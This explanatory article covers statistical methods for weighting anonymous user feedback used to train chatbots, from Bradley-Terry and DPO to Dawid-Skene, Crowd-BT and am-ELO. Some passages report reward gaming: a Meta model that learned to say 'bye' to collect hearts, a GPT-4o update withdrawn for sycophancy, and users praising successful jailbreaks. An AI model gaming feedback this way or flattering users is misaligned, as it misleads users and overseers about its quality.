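# Estimating the reliability of anonymous users whose feedback trains AI models

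## What user feedback is and who gives it

People who use an AI chatbot often give feedback on its answers by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, picking the better of two answers, or complaining in their next message. Companies train later versions of the model on some of this feedback. It comes from end users, who use the chatbot for their own purposes and were not hired to judge it. The company usually knows little about how skilled, careful or honest they are.

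Researchers who pay crowds of strangers to label data have faced a similar problem for decades. Their standard tool, the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, doesn't need an answer key. It estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together, from items that several raters judged. For anonymous users, reliability means how closely a user's votes match a stated target, such as the verdict of careful experts. It is less clear whether such methods can estimate this, because chatbot feedback lacks much of what they rely on.

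### Kinds of feedback

The simplest kind of feedback is a click on a button under an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and leave a heart. A side-by-side comparison takes a little more effort, because the user sees two answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Most training methods are designed for feedback in this form.

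Users also give feedback in their replies to the model. Someone who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot implies that the plot lacked something. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such replies into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing.

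Users also leave behavioural traces, such as copying an answer, skipping it or moving the mouse over it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such traces help predict which answer a person prefers. The subjects were 59 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, not end users. They questioned language models about topics they had picked while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through the webcam, their gaze. On 695 comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely above chance. A classifier that also used reading behaviour reached 64%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers used the test data to help pick the 50 most useful features. With all the features, the classifier reached 61%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data,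 partly because people have to scroll through long answers. Such traces may also reveal carelessness, since some workers barely read the answers they judged.

### From a vote to a trained model

Comparisons usually enter training through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

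If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of getting the user's vote. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to about 90%. The company trains a reward model, usually a second neural network, to produce the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

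Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, write out the loss that it minimises. Call the prompt x, the answer that won the vote y⁺ and the answer that lost y⁻. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under a frozen reference copy. Then

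h(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

loss = −log σ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )

averaged over all comparisons. The quantity h plays the part of the Bradley-Terry score. It is high when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference copy, and the constant β sets its scale. In words, training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, measured against where the model started.

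Neither formula has a term for who voted. Suppose A is the better answer and the model gives it a 90% chance of beating B. A vote's effect on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the opposite vote, so a correct vote for A has a strength of 0.1 and a mistaken vote for B has a strength of 0.9. These effects balance, and the scores stop changing, when there are nine correct votes for each mistaken one. With enough votes, the model's probability for A therefore matches A's share of the votes, regardless of their quality, and users who click at random move the probabilities for every comparison towards 50%.

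Users give thumbs and hearts to single answers, so learning from them requires a different training method. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one used at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would get a heart and used its prediction as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model had learned to end conversations, because that is when users tend to leave hearts.

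Han and colleagues counted every answer without a heart as a negative example. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, object to that practice in general, because a satisfied user may not react and some kinds of answer draw more reactions than others. A user reacts only if they like the answer and bother to act. If 0.1% of answers get a reaction, users might like 10% of answers and react to 1% of those, or like 50% and react to 0.2% of those. Wang, Yang and colleagues use the text of the prompt and answer to estimate separately the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that a user who likes it reacts. Their proof that this recovers true preferences assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, and they tested the method on simulated users whose behaviour they generated from annotated datasets.

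### What the companies do with it

The four large chatbot companies all tell users that feedback may be used to improve their models, but they explain little about how. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detail. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs votes, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but even if they do, a thumbs vote lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation around it, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

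Google has a similar rule. Gemini users can switch off the setting that lets their chats train models, but if they then send feedback, Google may use it together with the last 24 hours of their chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation around a thumbs vote for up to five years and may train on it. A separate Anthropic page says that the company doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but may train on a conversation if a user votes on it. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data, and says in its notice on business chats that it may also use people's feedback to improve its AI.

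A vote can come from someone who has kept all their other conversations out of training. The training data may then contain little from that person beyond the vote and the conversation around it.

### How much feedback one user leaves

Few users press the feedback buttons. Wang, Li and colleagues say that 1–3% do, and that those users often hold extreme opinions. They took the figure from a 2024 source and did not measure it. Chang and colleagues repeat the figure from them, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Han and colleagues used Meta's own traffic and found a heart on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

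Public figures for votes per user are hard to find, but at Meta's rate of 0.1%, a person who reads a thousand answers leaves one heart on average. Presumably a few people leave many and most leave none. So few votes would make a user's accuracy hard to estimate even if the correct answers were known. For a user whose true accuracy is 75%, an estimate from ten checked votes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good judge from someone guessing almost at random.

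Complaints in conversation are more common. Wang, Li and colleagues used 88,920 conversations that GPT-4 had checked for signs of user satisfaction. GPT-4 marked about 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. These labels are GPT-4's interpretation of what users wrote, rather than votes the users cast.

### Users compared with paid raters

Whoever runs a paid rating task chooses the items, gives the same item to several raters, mixes in test questions with known answers, and can refuse to pay for bad work. Chang and colleagues admitted only workers with long and well-rated records, asked them to summarize each conversation, and used gaze data to check how much of the answers they had read. They removed 24 of the 83 workers.

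End users write their own prompts and vote on the answers they get. Usually nobody else sees those answers, so there is no second opinion to compare with the vote. The company could add test questions, but each one would take up the time of a person who came for something else. It also can't dock users' pay for careless votes, because they aren't paid.

Users, however, know what they asked for. A paid rater who reads "make this shorter" has to guess how short and for whom. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Paid raters also don't always know the subject. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reported that Google had made it harder for its contractors to decline topics outside their expertise.

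Users' anonymity varies, and a company can estimate a user's reliability only if it can connect that user's votes with one another. Google requires people to sign in before they can rate a Gemini answer, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, so each vote is initially attached to an account. After human review, Google keeps the feedback for up to three years without that link. Anthropic removes the user ID before it uses feedback and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. It does not specify whether two votes by the same person stay connected under a random label. If they don't, nobody working with the data can calculate that person's reliability. Google Cloud describes feedback on its version of Gemini simply as anonymous.

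When a service lets people vote without signing in, the operator may have only a browser cookie, which the user can delete, or an IP address, which a whole office may share, to tell them apart. Accounts are more reliable, but one person can open several.

### Feedback in WildChat and LMSYS

Liu and colleagues examined what users' reactions contain in two public collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. The LMSYS collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and contains more odd or ill-defined requests.

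The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback and examined samples of a thousand messages of each kind. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also of the lowest quality. Among them, the researchers found people trying to "jailbreak" the model (get past its safety rules) and praising it when it complied. This praise may be sincere, but a company that rewarded whatever users praised would be training its model to break the rules.

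Liu and colleagues first trained two small models to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. On WildBench, a test built from hard real-world requests, this lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 26.0 to between 21 and 24 but raised Mistral-7B's. Next they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either using the user's complaint or from the original prompt alone, and trained the small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when the rewrites used complaints from WildChat and 6.38 when they did not. On WildBench, using the complaints led to lower scores than leaving them out, 23.4 against 28.0 for Vicuna and 31.8 against 51.7 for Mistral. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

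Some of this noise comes from the model used to detect feedback, not from users. When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their own labels on full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback in them. Many of the "complaints" in training were therefore probably not complaints. Using a different method, Wang, Li and colleagues did get gains from the feedback of dissatisfied WildChat users. They used the criticised answer as the rejected response in DPO and a fresh answer from the model as the preferred one, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Raw feedback seems to carry a usable signal, but how much a model gains from it depends heavily on the method. Both teams gave every user the same weight.

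### Four reasons for a bad vote

A user's vote can differ from the judgment of the company's experts for several reasons. The user may lack expertise, as when someone who cannot program prefers tidy-looking code that doesn't run. The user may be careless and click without reading. The user may also have different values, such as a taste for blunt answers where the experts reward tact, in which case the vote still accurately reflects the user's own preference. Or the user may intend to deceive, perhaps to make a rival's model look worse.

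The usual summary of reliability is a single accuracy p_j, the share of user j's votes that match the target. Sometimes it appears as b_j = 2p_j − 1, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfection. Very different people can share the same number. Take some invented users who all have p_j = 0.75:

- A careless user reads half of the answers and always judges those correctly, but flips a coin on the rest.
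- A cook is always right about recipes and guesses about code, and votes equally often on each.
- A lover of short answers judges carefully but disagrees with the experts on a quarter of comparisons, the ones where they prefer the longer answer.
- A saboteur votes honestly three times out of four to build up a good record, then votes against the better answer whenever a certain product comes up.

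Giving all of them the same reduced weight suits only the careless user. The cook's feedback should get full weight on recipes and none on code. The user who prefers short answers isn't mistaken about their own preferences, and reducing their weight sides with the experts on a matter of taste. The saboteur's votes would still count where they do the most damage, so the company would want to remove that account or at least distrust it on the product in question.

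The pattern of errors could in principle distinguish these people, since the careless user's mistakes are random and the others' cluster by topic, style or product. Detecting a cluster requires many votes from the same person and some way of knowing which were wrong.

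## Estimating reliability when several users judge the same answers

A chatbot company could show the same prompt and two answers to several users and compare their votes, since raters in paid tasks also judge overlapping items. A user who often agrees with people who tend to be right is probably a good judge, though nobody knows at the start who those people are.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one right answer. It describes each rater by a table of error rates, the confusion matrix, with entries

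π_j(k, l) = the probability that user j answers l when the right answer is k

If the options are "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", each user's matrix has three rows and three columns. Each row adds up to 1, which leaves six numbers to estimate. The matrix can capture bias as well as overall skill. For example, a user who favours whichever answer appears first might be right 90% of the time when the first answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the second is.

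The model also assumes that, given the correct answer to an item, one user's mistake doesn't change the chance that another user makes one. Two users who are each wrong on 20% of items should then both be wrong on only 4%, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. The assumption fails when an answer is wrong in a way that fools many people, and the model then treats their shared mistake as a sign of accuracy.

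Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, also analyse simpler versions. In the simplest, each user j has the same accuracy p_j on every item. When there are two options, researchers call this the one-coin model, because it is as if each user tossed a biased coin to decide whether to vote correctly. The two-coin model gives each user a separate accuracy for each option that could be correct, so it can still represent a user who favours whichever option comes first.

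### Weighing votes when the accuracies are known

Suppose the company knows every p_j, and that before the vote either answer is equally likely to be the better one. If A is better, user j votes for A with probability p_j. If B is better, j votes for A with probability 1 − p_j. By Bayes' rule, j's vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by p_j / (1 − p_j), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Because users err independently, the company can multiply the factors for all of them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

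log( P(A is better) / P(B is better) ) = (sum of w_j over users who chose A) − (sum of w_j over users who chose B)

w_j = log( p_j / (1 − p_j) )

The best rule is therefore a weighted vote. A user who answers by flipping a coin has a weight of 0. A user who is right only 25% of the time has a weight of −1.10, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

If three users have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. When the first chooses A and the other two choose B, the weighted sum favours A by about 1.4, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The first user is therefore right with probability 0.80, although a majority vote would pick B. The other two can never outweigh the first, so the weighted vote is right on 90% of items, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

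For accuracies near 50%, w_j is roughly 2b_j, where b_j is the rescaled accuracy 2p_j − 1. The approximation gives 0.40 for an accuracy of 0.6, which is almost exact, and 1.60 for an accuracy of 0.9, which is too low. Li and Yu nevertheless recommend weights proportional to b_j. These weights are bounded, whereas the exact weight, log(p_j / (1 − p_j)), grows without limit as p_j approaches 1, which causes trouble when the accuracies are only estimates.

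### Estimating the accuracies too

When the accuracies are unknown, the usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. Let q_i be the current probability that A is the better answer in comparison i. The E-step calculates q_i from the current accuracies, and the M-step recalculates the accuracies from q_i:

E-step: q_i = σ( sum of w_j over users who chose A − sum of w_j over users who chose B )

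M-step: p_j = the average, over the comparisons that user j judged, of the probability that j's vote was right

That probability is q_i if j chose A and 1 − q_i if j chose B. Here σ, the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, turns log-odds into a probability.

Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the same two steps for full confusion matrices. Let ρ(k) be the share of items whose right answer is k, and q_i(k) the probability that k is the right answer to item i. Then

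E-step: q_i(k) is proportional to ρ(k) × the product of π_j(k, j's answer) over the users who judged i

M-step: π_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over the items where j answered l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all the items j judged)

and the new ρ(k) is the average of q_i(k) over all items.

A small invented example shows the one-coin version at work. Five users judge the same six comparisons:

| Comparison | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Majority | Probability of A after first E-step |
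|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A | 0.99 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B | 0.04 |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A | 0.96 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A | B | 0.04 |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A | 0.96 |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B | 0.86 |

The calculation starts by treating the majority's choice as right. Users 1 and 2 match it on five comparisons out of six, users 3 and 4 on four, and user 5 on three. Their accuracies are therefore 0.83, 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50, and their weights are 1.61, 1.61, 0.69, 0.69 and 0. On comparison 6, users 1 and 2 have a combined weight of 3.22 for A, and the other three have 1.39 for B. The E-step therefore gives A a probability of 0.86, reversing the majority's choice.

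The M-step then raises the estimated accuracy of users 1 and 2 to 0.95, because their votes are probably right on all six comparisons. The estimates for users 3 and 4 fall to 0.52, and the estimate for user 5 falls to 0.36. With these accuracies, the next E-step gives A a probability of 0.998 on comparison 6.

Further rounds push the accuracies of users 1 and 2 towards 1 and their weights towards infinity. Six comparisons are too few to justify such confidence. The estimate comes from these two users never disagreeing, which would also happen if they were one person with two accounts.

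EM never makes the recorded votes less probable from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so the starting point matters. Researchers commonly start from a majority vote, and some start from an analysis of how often each pair of raters agrees. The starting point also determines whether EM reaches a solution or its reverse, in which every right answer is flipped and every p_j becomes 1 − p_j, because both make the recorded votes equally probable.

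Li and Yu prove an error bound for a single round of their method when every rater judges every item. The proof requires the average accuracy to be at least 57% with 100 raters and 94% with five, so that the initial majority vote is mostly right. In practice, the method often works under weaker conditions.

### Richer models and their cost

Users differ in more ways than a single accuracy can express, but each refinement has to be estimated from the same votes. For 1,000 users and 5,000 items with two options, the numbers to estimate are:

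| Model | Per user, item or group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One-coin | One accuracy per user | 1,000 |
| Two-coin | Two accuracies per user | 2,000 |
| GLAD | One ability per user and one difficulty per item | 6,000 |
| Five groups of similar users | Two accuracies per group and each user's group | 10 accuracies and 1,000 group memberships |
| Twenty topics | One accuracy per user and topic | 20,000 |

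GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, takes the difficulty of items into account. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, user j has ability e_j, item i has difficulty d_i, and

P(user j is right on item i) = σ( e_j / exp(d_i) )

A user with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 62% of the time on an item of difficulty 1.4. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower a user's estimated ability less. The drawback is that every new item needs its own difficulty. In user feedback, almost every conversation produces a new item, so the number of difficulties would grow as fast as the number of votes. *A Provably Improved Algorithm for Crowdsourcing with Hard and Easy Tasks* (2023) describes a simpler model with only two hidden types of item and a separate reliability for each user on each type.

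Shrinkage towards a common prior deals with users who cast few votes. The company assumes that accuracies cluster around an average and counts that average as a number of extra votes. If the average is 0.7 and worth ten votes, then

p_j = (7 + j's right votes) / (10 + all of j's votes)

Within EM, the number of right votes is the sum of the probabilities that each vote is right. With shrinkage, a user with four right votes out of four gets an estimated reliability of 0.79 instead of 1, and a weight of 1.30 instead of infinity. A user with 90 right votes out of 100 gets 0.88, close to the raw 0.90. Shrinkage adds only two parameters, which describe the prior, and it protects against absurd weights. But the company still learns little about a user with four votes, because that user's estimate comes mostly from the average across users.

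Other models group raters with similar confusion matrices, so that votes from the whole group help estimate the matrix of a rater with few votes. Jin and colleagues describe an early version in which the researcher has to choose the number of groups, and a later one that estimates it. Both versions still need enough votes from each rater to identify the rater's group.

Estimating a separate accuracy for each topic would suit someone like the cook who guesses about code. But with ten votes and twenty topics, a user has only half a vote per topic on average. A model needs less data from each user if it describes users, items and votes by features, such as the device or the time a vote took, and estimates one coefficient for each feature across all users. If hurried votes are usually worse, the company can discount a hurried vote even from someone it has never seen before. Mouse movements like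 those that Chang and colleagues recorded could serve as such features.

### Linking comparisons through scores

The models above treat each comparison as a separate item, so users can be checked against one another only if they judged the same pair. If the same answers or AI models appear in many pairs, Bradley-Terry scores can link those pairs. For example, if votes favor A over B and B over C, then A should beat C, which gives some evidence about the reliability of a user who was the only one to compare A with C.

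Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined such scores with the one-coin model. In their Crowd-BT model,

P(user j chooses A over B) = p_j · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − p_j) · σ(r_B − r_A)

An accuracy of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, 0.5 makes every vote a coin flip, and 0 reverses the preference. The algorithm first fits the scores as if every user were perfectly accurate, then alternates between fitting the accuracies and the scores. It also gives each item one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent, because otherwise the score of an item that never loses would grow without limit.

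Chen and colleagues first tested this on 4,000 simulated comparisons of 100 items. When the simulated raters had an average accuracy of 67%, plain Bradley-Terry put 80.0% of item pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT put 86.9%. When the average was 33%, Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly because it had reversed the ranking. Starting from each rater's results on five comparisons with known answers raised that figure to 89.7%.

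The gain was smaller on real data. Using 12,728 judgments by 624 crowdworkers about which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, against 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. The researchers also developed a method for choosing which rater should judge which pair next. It reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labelling cost. A company can't use that method on ordinary feedback because it doesn't assign the comparisons.

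Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a different formula, the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(user j chooses A over B) = σ( β_j · (r_A − r_B) )

Here β_j is 1 for an ideal judge, 0 for someone who clicks at random and −1 for someone who reverses every preference. The two models make different predictions when one answer is far better. If the scores differ by 1, a Crowd-BT user with p_j = 0.75 and a Boltzmann-rational user with β_j = 0.5 both choose the better answer about 62% of the time. If the scores differ by 8, the Crowd-BT user chooses it 75% of the time and the Boltzmann-rational user 98%. Crowd-BT suits a user who leaves some answers unread, while the Boltzmann-rational model suits one who reads them but misses small differences.

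Because the formula multiplies two unknowns, β_j and the score gap, the likelihood is hard to maximise directly. Shejole and colleagues introduce an auxiliary random quantity for each comparison, known as a Pólya-Gamma variable. If its value were known, the log-likelihood would be a quadratic function of β_j or of the scores, with the other held fixed, and easy to maximise. EM uses its expected value κ instead. Let d be the score of the answer the user chose minus the score of the other, and let z = β_j · d. Then

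E-step: κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z) for each comparison, or 1/4 if z = 0

M-step: β_j = (half the sum of d) / (the sum of κ·d², plus 1), over the comparisons j judged

The "plus 1" comes from a prior that pulls β_j towards 0. Suppose a user judged four comparisons in which the scores differed by 1, and chose the higher-scoring answer in three. With κ near 1/4, β_j is about 0.5, whereas without the prior it would be about 1. The M-step then holds the β_j fixed, solves a set of linear equations for the scores, and repeats both updates until the values stop changing. The algorithm also rescales the scores after each round, since doubling all of them and halving every β_j would leave the predictions unchanged.

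Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough data, any solution where the M-step can stop is close to the best one for that step. The case for the method still depends on its experiments, because the theorem's conditions are far from practice and the algorithm as a whole may settle on a solution that isn't the most probable one. The required number of comparisons grows with the number of users times the number of items. For FaceAge, one of their test datasets, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons. The theorem also requires scores between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even an ideal judge would prefer the best item to the worst only 55% of the time.

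In FaceAge, crowdworkers judged which of two people looked older. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. The gain may be tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. On a version of the reading-difficulty data, the new method scored 69.6%, Crowd-BT 70.0% and plain Bradley-Terry 68.0%. The new method's clearest advantage over Crowd-BT was speed. It took 7 seconds on FaceAge, while Crowd-BT took 138.

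The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge. The spammers clicked at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or reversed their preferences. As their share rose to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry got substantially worse, while the new method stayed among the best.

### Voter ability in Chatbot Arena

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, applied almost the same formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. The items are AI models instead of single answers, so thousands of votes bear on a few scores. Many such rankings use Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts two scores after each match and gives different results if the matches come in a different order. The am-ELO method fits all the votes at once and replaces Elo's fixed scale with an ability θ_j for each voter:

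P(voter j prefers model A to model B) = σ( θ_j · (R_A − R_B) )

The method requires the voters' abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are competent. Without that condition, two of five runs from random starting points produced one ranking, and the other three produced its reverse.

The voters were visitors to the website rather than hired annotators. Only 42 of them had cast at least 50 votes each, and the researchers kept just those voters' comparisons, 4,321 out of 33,000. They measured how well each method predicted votes by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Adding voter abilities raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.758, a modest gain given that each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.007.

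To test whether the method could find bad voters, Liu, Li and colleagues altered the votes of up to half of the voters. Nearly all the altered voters received abilities below 0, and the method scored about 90% at identifying them on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the "random" condition turned every win into a tie or a win for the other model, so these voters contradicted their original choices far more than someone clicking at random would. A real random clicker would have an ability near 0 and be harder to distinguish from a weak but honest judge.

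A voter's ability θ_j reflects how well their votes agree with the overall ranking of models, not how well they judge particular answers. Someone who mostly asks about a subject in which a low-ranked model excels could judge every answer correctly and still receive a low θ_j.

### When weighting beats a majority vote

Majority voting needs no estimates, and it is sometimes the best possible rule. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an ideal rule that uses every rater's true error rates. Suppose an odd number of raters, all with the same accuracy p above 50%, judge items with two options, and the first option is correct for a fraction ν of the items. Then majority voting matches the ideal rule on every item if ν is between 1 − p and p.

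Under log-odds weighting, the votes of raters with the same accuracy p have equal weight, so the narrowest majority leads by one vote, worth log(p / (1 − p)). Only prior knowledge that one option is usually right can outweigh that lead. If three raters are each 70% accurate and one option is right on 80% of items, the ideal rule chooses that option even when the vote is 2–1 against it. In a simulation of this case, majority voting was right on 78.6% of items and the ideal rule on 84.1%.

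A company that shows two answers in random order keeps ν at about 50%, so among equally accurate users it can't do better than a majority vote. Weighting votes can help only if users differ in accuracy, and small differences may not be enough. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority vote is still best because the two weaker users together outweigh the strongest. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, it is better to follow the strongest user. If only two users vote and they disagree, there is no majority, so knowing which one is more accurate always helps. For users with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, following the better one is right 90% of the time, while breaking ties with a coin flip is right 75% of the time.

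Collecting more votes is another way to get the right answer. Li and Yu show that when M users with an average accuracy of 60% judge every item, the majority's expected error rate is at most exp(−0.02M). This guarantees an expected error rate below 5% with 150 votes per item, although about 65 are enough in practice if everyone's accuracy is 60%. Weighting the votes can reduce the number needed. *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that needs far fewer votes than majority voting for the same reliability, and shows that it eventually does as well as a rule that is given each worker's reliability.

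Purificato and colleagues also compared methods on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The table shows the share of items each method got right. Iterative weighted voting is Li and Yu's method, and BWA is a Bayesian method.

| Dataset | Options | Votes per item | Majority vote | Iterative weighted voting | BWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Product | 2 | 3 | 90.5% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| MS | 10 | 4 | 70.7% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
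| ZC_in | 2 | 5 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| SP | 2 | 5 | 88.7% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| SP_amt | 2 | 20 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CF_amt | 5 | 20 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Weighting made no difference with 20 votes per item. With three to five votes, it added 1 to 9 percentage points, and it helped most on the dataset with ten options. In the same study, the Dawid-Skene model and GLAD scored close to random guessing on three of the datasets. Both models can start from a majority vote, so a software fault is a likelier explanation than a weakness in the models.

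In the four datasets where weighting helped, the average rater had judged more than 60 items, enough to estimate a rater's accuracy reasonably well. Shejole and colleagues ran simulations in which 500 users made an average of four to 200 comparisons each. When some users reversed their preferences, the models that estimate reliability outperformed plain Bradley-Terry across the whole range. When the worst users clicked at random, plain Bradley-Terry did better if users averaged few comparisons, because the errors in estimating 500 reliabilities outweighed the benefit. People rarely react to answers, so even four votes is a lot to expect from an end user.

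## How much the votes alone can reveal

Before fitting any of these models, a company can check whether its votes can determine users' reliabilities. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it down to a single value. A fitting program will return a number even for a parameter that isn't identifiable, but other numbers would fit the votes equally well. Whether reliability is identifiable depends mostly on which users judged the same items.

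### What agreement between users shows

Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and code the right answer in the same way. In the one-coin model, user j's vote is then the right answer multiplied by z_j, where z_j is +1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. The average of z_j is p_j − (1 − p_j), which equals b_j. When users 1 and 2 judge the same item, the product of their votes is

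(right answer · z_1) · (right answer · z_2) = z_1 · z_2

because the right answer multiplied by itself is always 1. The model assumes that users err independently, so the average of this product is the product of the averages:

c_12 = b_1 · b_2

The company can calculate c_12 without knowing a single right answer. It is the share of common items on which the two users agree, minus the share on which they disagree. With three users there are three such numbers, and combining them isolates one user:

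c_12 · c_13 / c_23 = (b_1 b_2)(b_1 b_3) / (b_2 b_3) = b_1²

For example, three invented users with b = 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 are right on 90%, 70% and 60% of items. Users 1 and 2 agree on 66% of items, users 1 and 3 on 58%, and users 2 and 3 on 54%. So c_12 = 0.32, c_13 = 0.16 and c_23 = 0.08, and the formula gives b_1² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64. If user 1 is better than chance, b_1 is 0.8. Dividing c_12 and c_13 by 0.8 then gives b_2 = 0.4 and b_3 = 0.2.

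Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, built an estimation method on this formula. To estimate one user's reliability, their algorithm picks the two other users whose votes are most strongly correlated with each other, because dividing by a correlation close to zero magnifies any error in it. For example, if the invented users 2 and 3 happen to agree on 52 of 100 common items instead of the expected 54, c_23 comes out as 0.04 and b_1² as 1.28, which is impossible. The standard error of c_23 is about 1/√n for n common items, so reducing it to a tenth of the expected 0.08 would take about 15,500 common items.

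A fourth user makes it possible to test the one-coin model. Four users form six pairs, two more than the number of reliabilities to estimate. Under the model, c_12 · c_34 should equal c_13 · c_24. If the two products differ by more than chance allows, something in the model is wrong. The model can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if all the users make the same mistakes.

### Two users, one user, and votes without accounts

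The votes of two users reveal only the product of their reliabilities, b_1 · b_2. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes a family of pairs whose product is 0.24. One user could be right on 80% of items and the other on 70%, or one on 90% and the other on 65%. Either way, both vote for A on 31% of items, both vote for B on 31%, and they split in each direction on 19%. Adding a third user who guesses at random doesn't help, because the product of that user's reliability with anyone else's is zero. Bonald and Combes show that at least three users must have nonzero reliability for the votes to determine each user's reliability.

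The product does set a minimum for each user's b. Since no b can exceed 1, a product of 0.24 means that each b is at least 0.24, provided that both users are better than chance. Each user is therefore right on at least 62% of items, which is also how often they agree. Two users who agreed on 95% of items would each have to be at least 95% accurate, if they erred independently.

Two users can be enough if their common items fall into two groups and A is right more often in one than in the other. Suppose the users have b_1 = 0.6 and b_2 = 0.4, and A is right on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. User 1 votes for A on 38% of the first group and 62% of the second, a difference of 24 points. User 2 votes for A on 42% and 58%, a difference of 16 points. Each difference is the user's b times the same 40 points, so b_2 is two thirds of b_1. Combined with the product b_1 × b_2 = 0.24, this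 gives b_1 = 0.6 and b_2 = 0.4. The company does not need to know how often A is right in either group.

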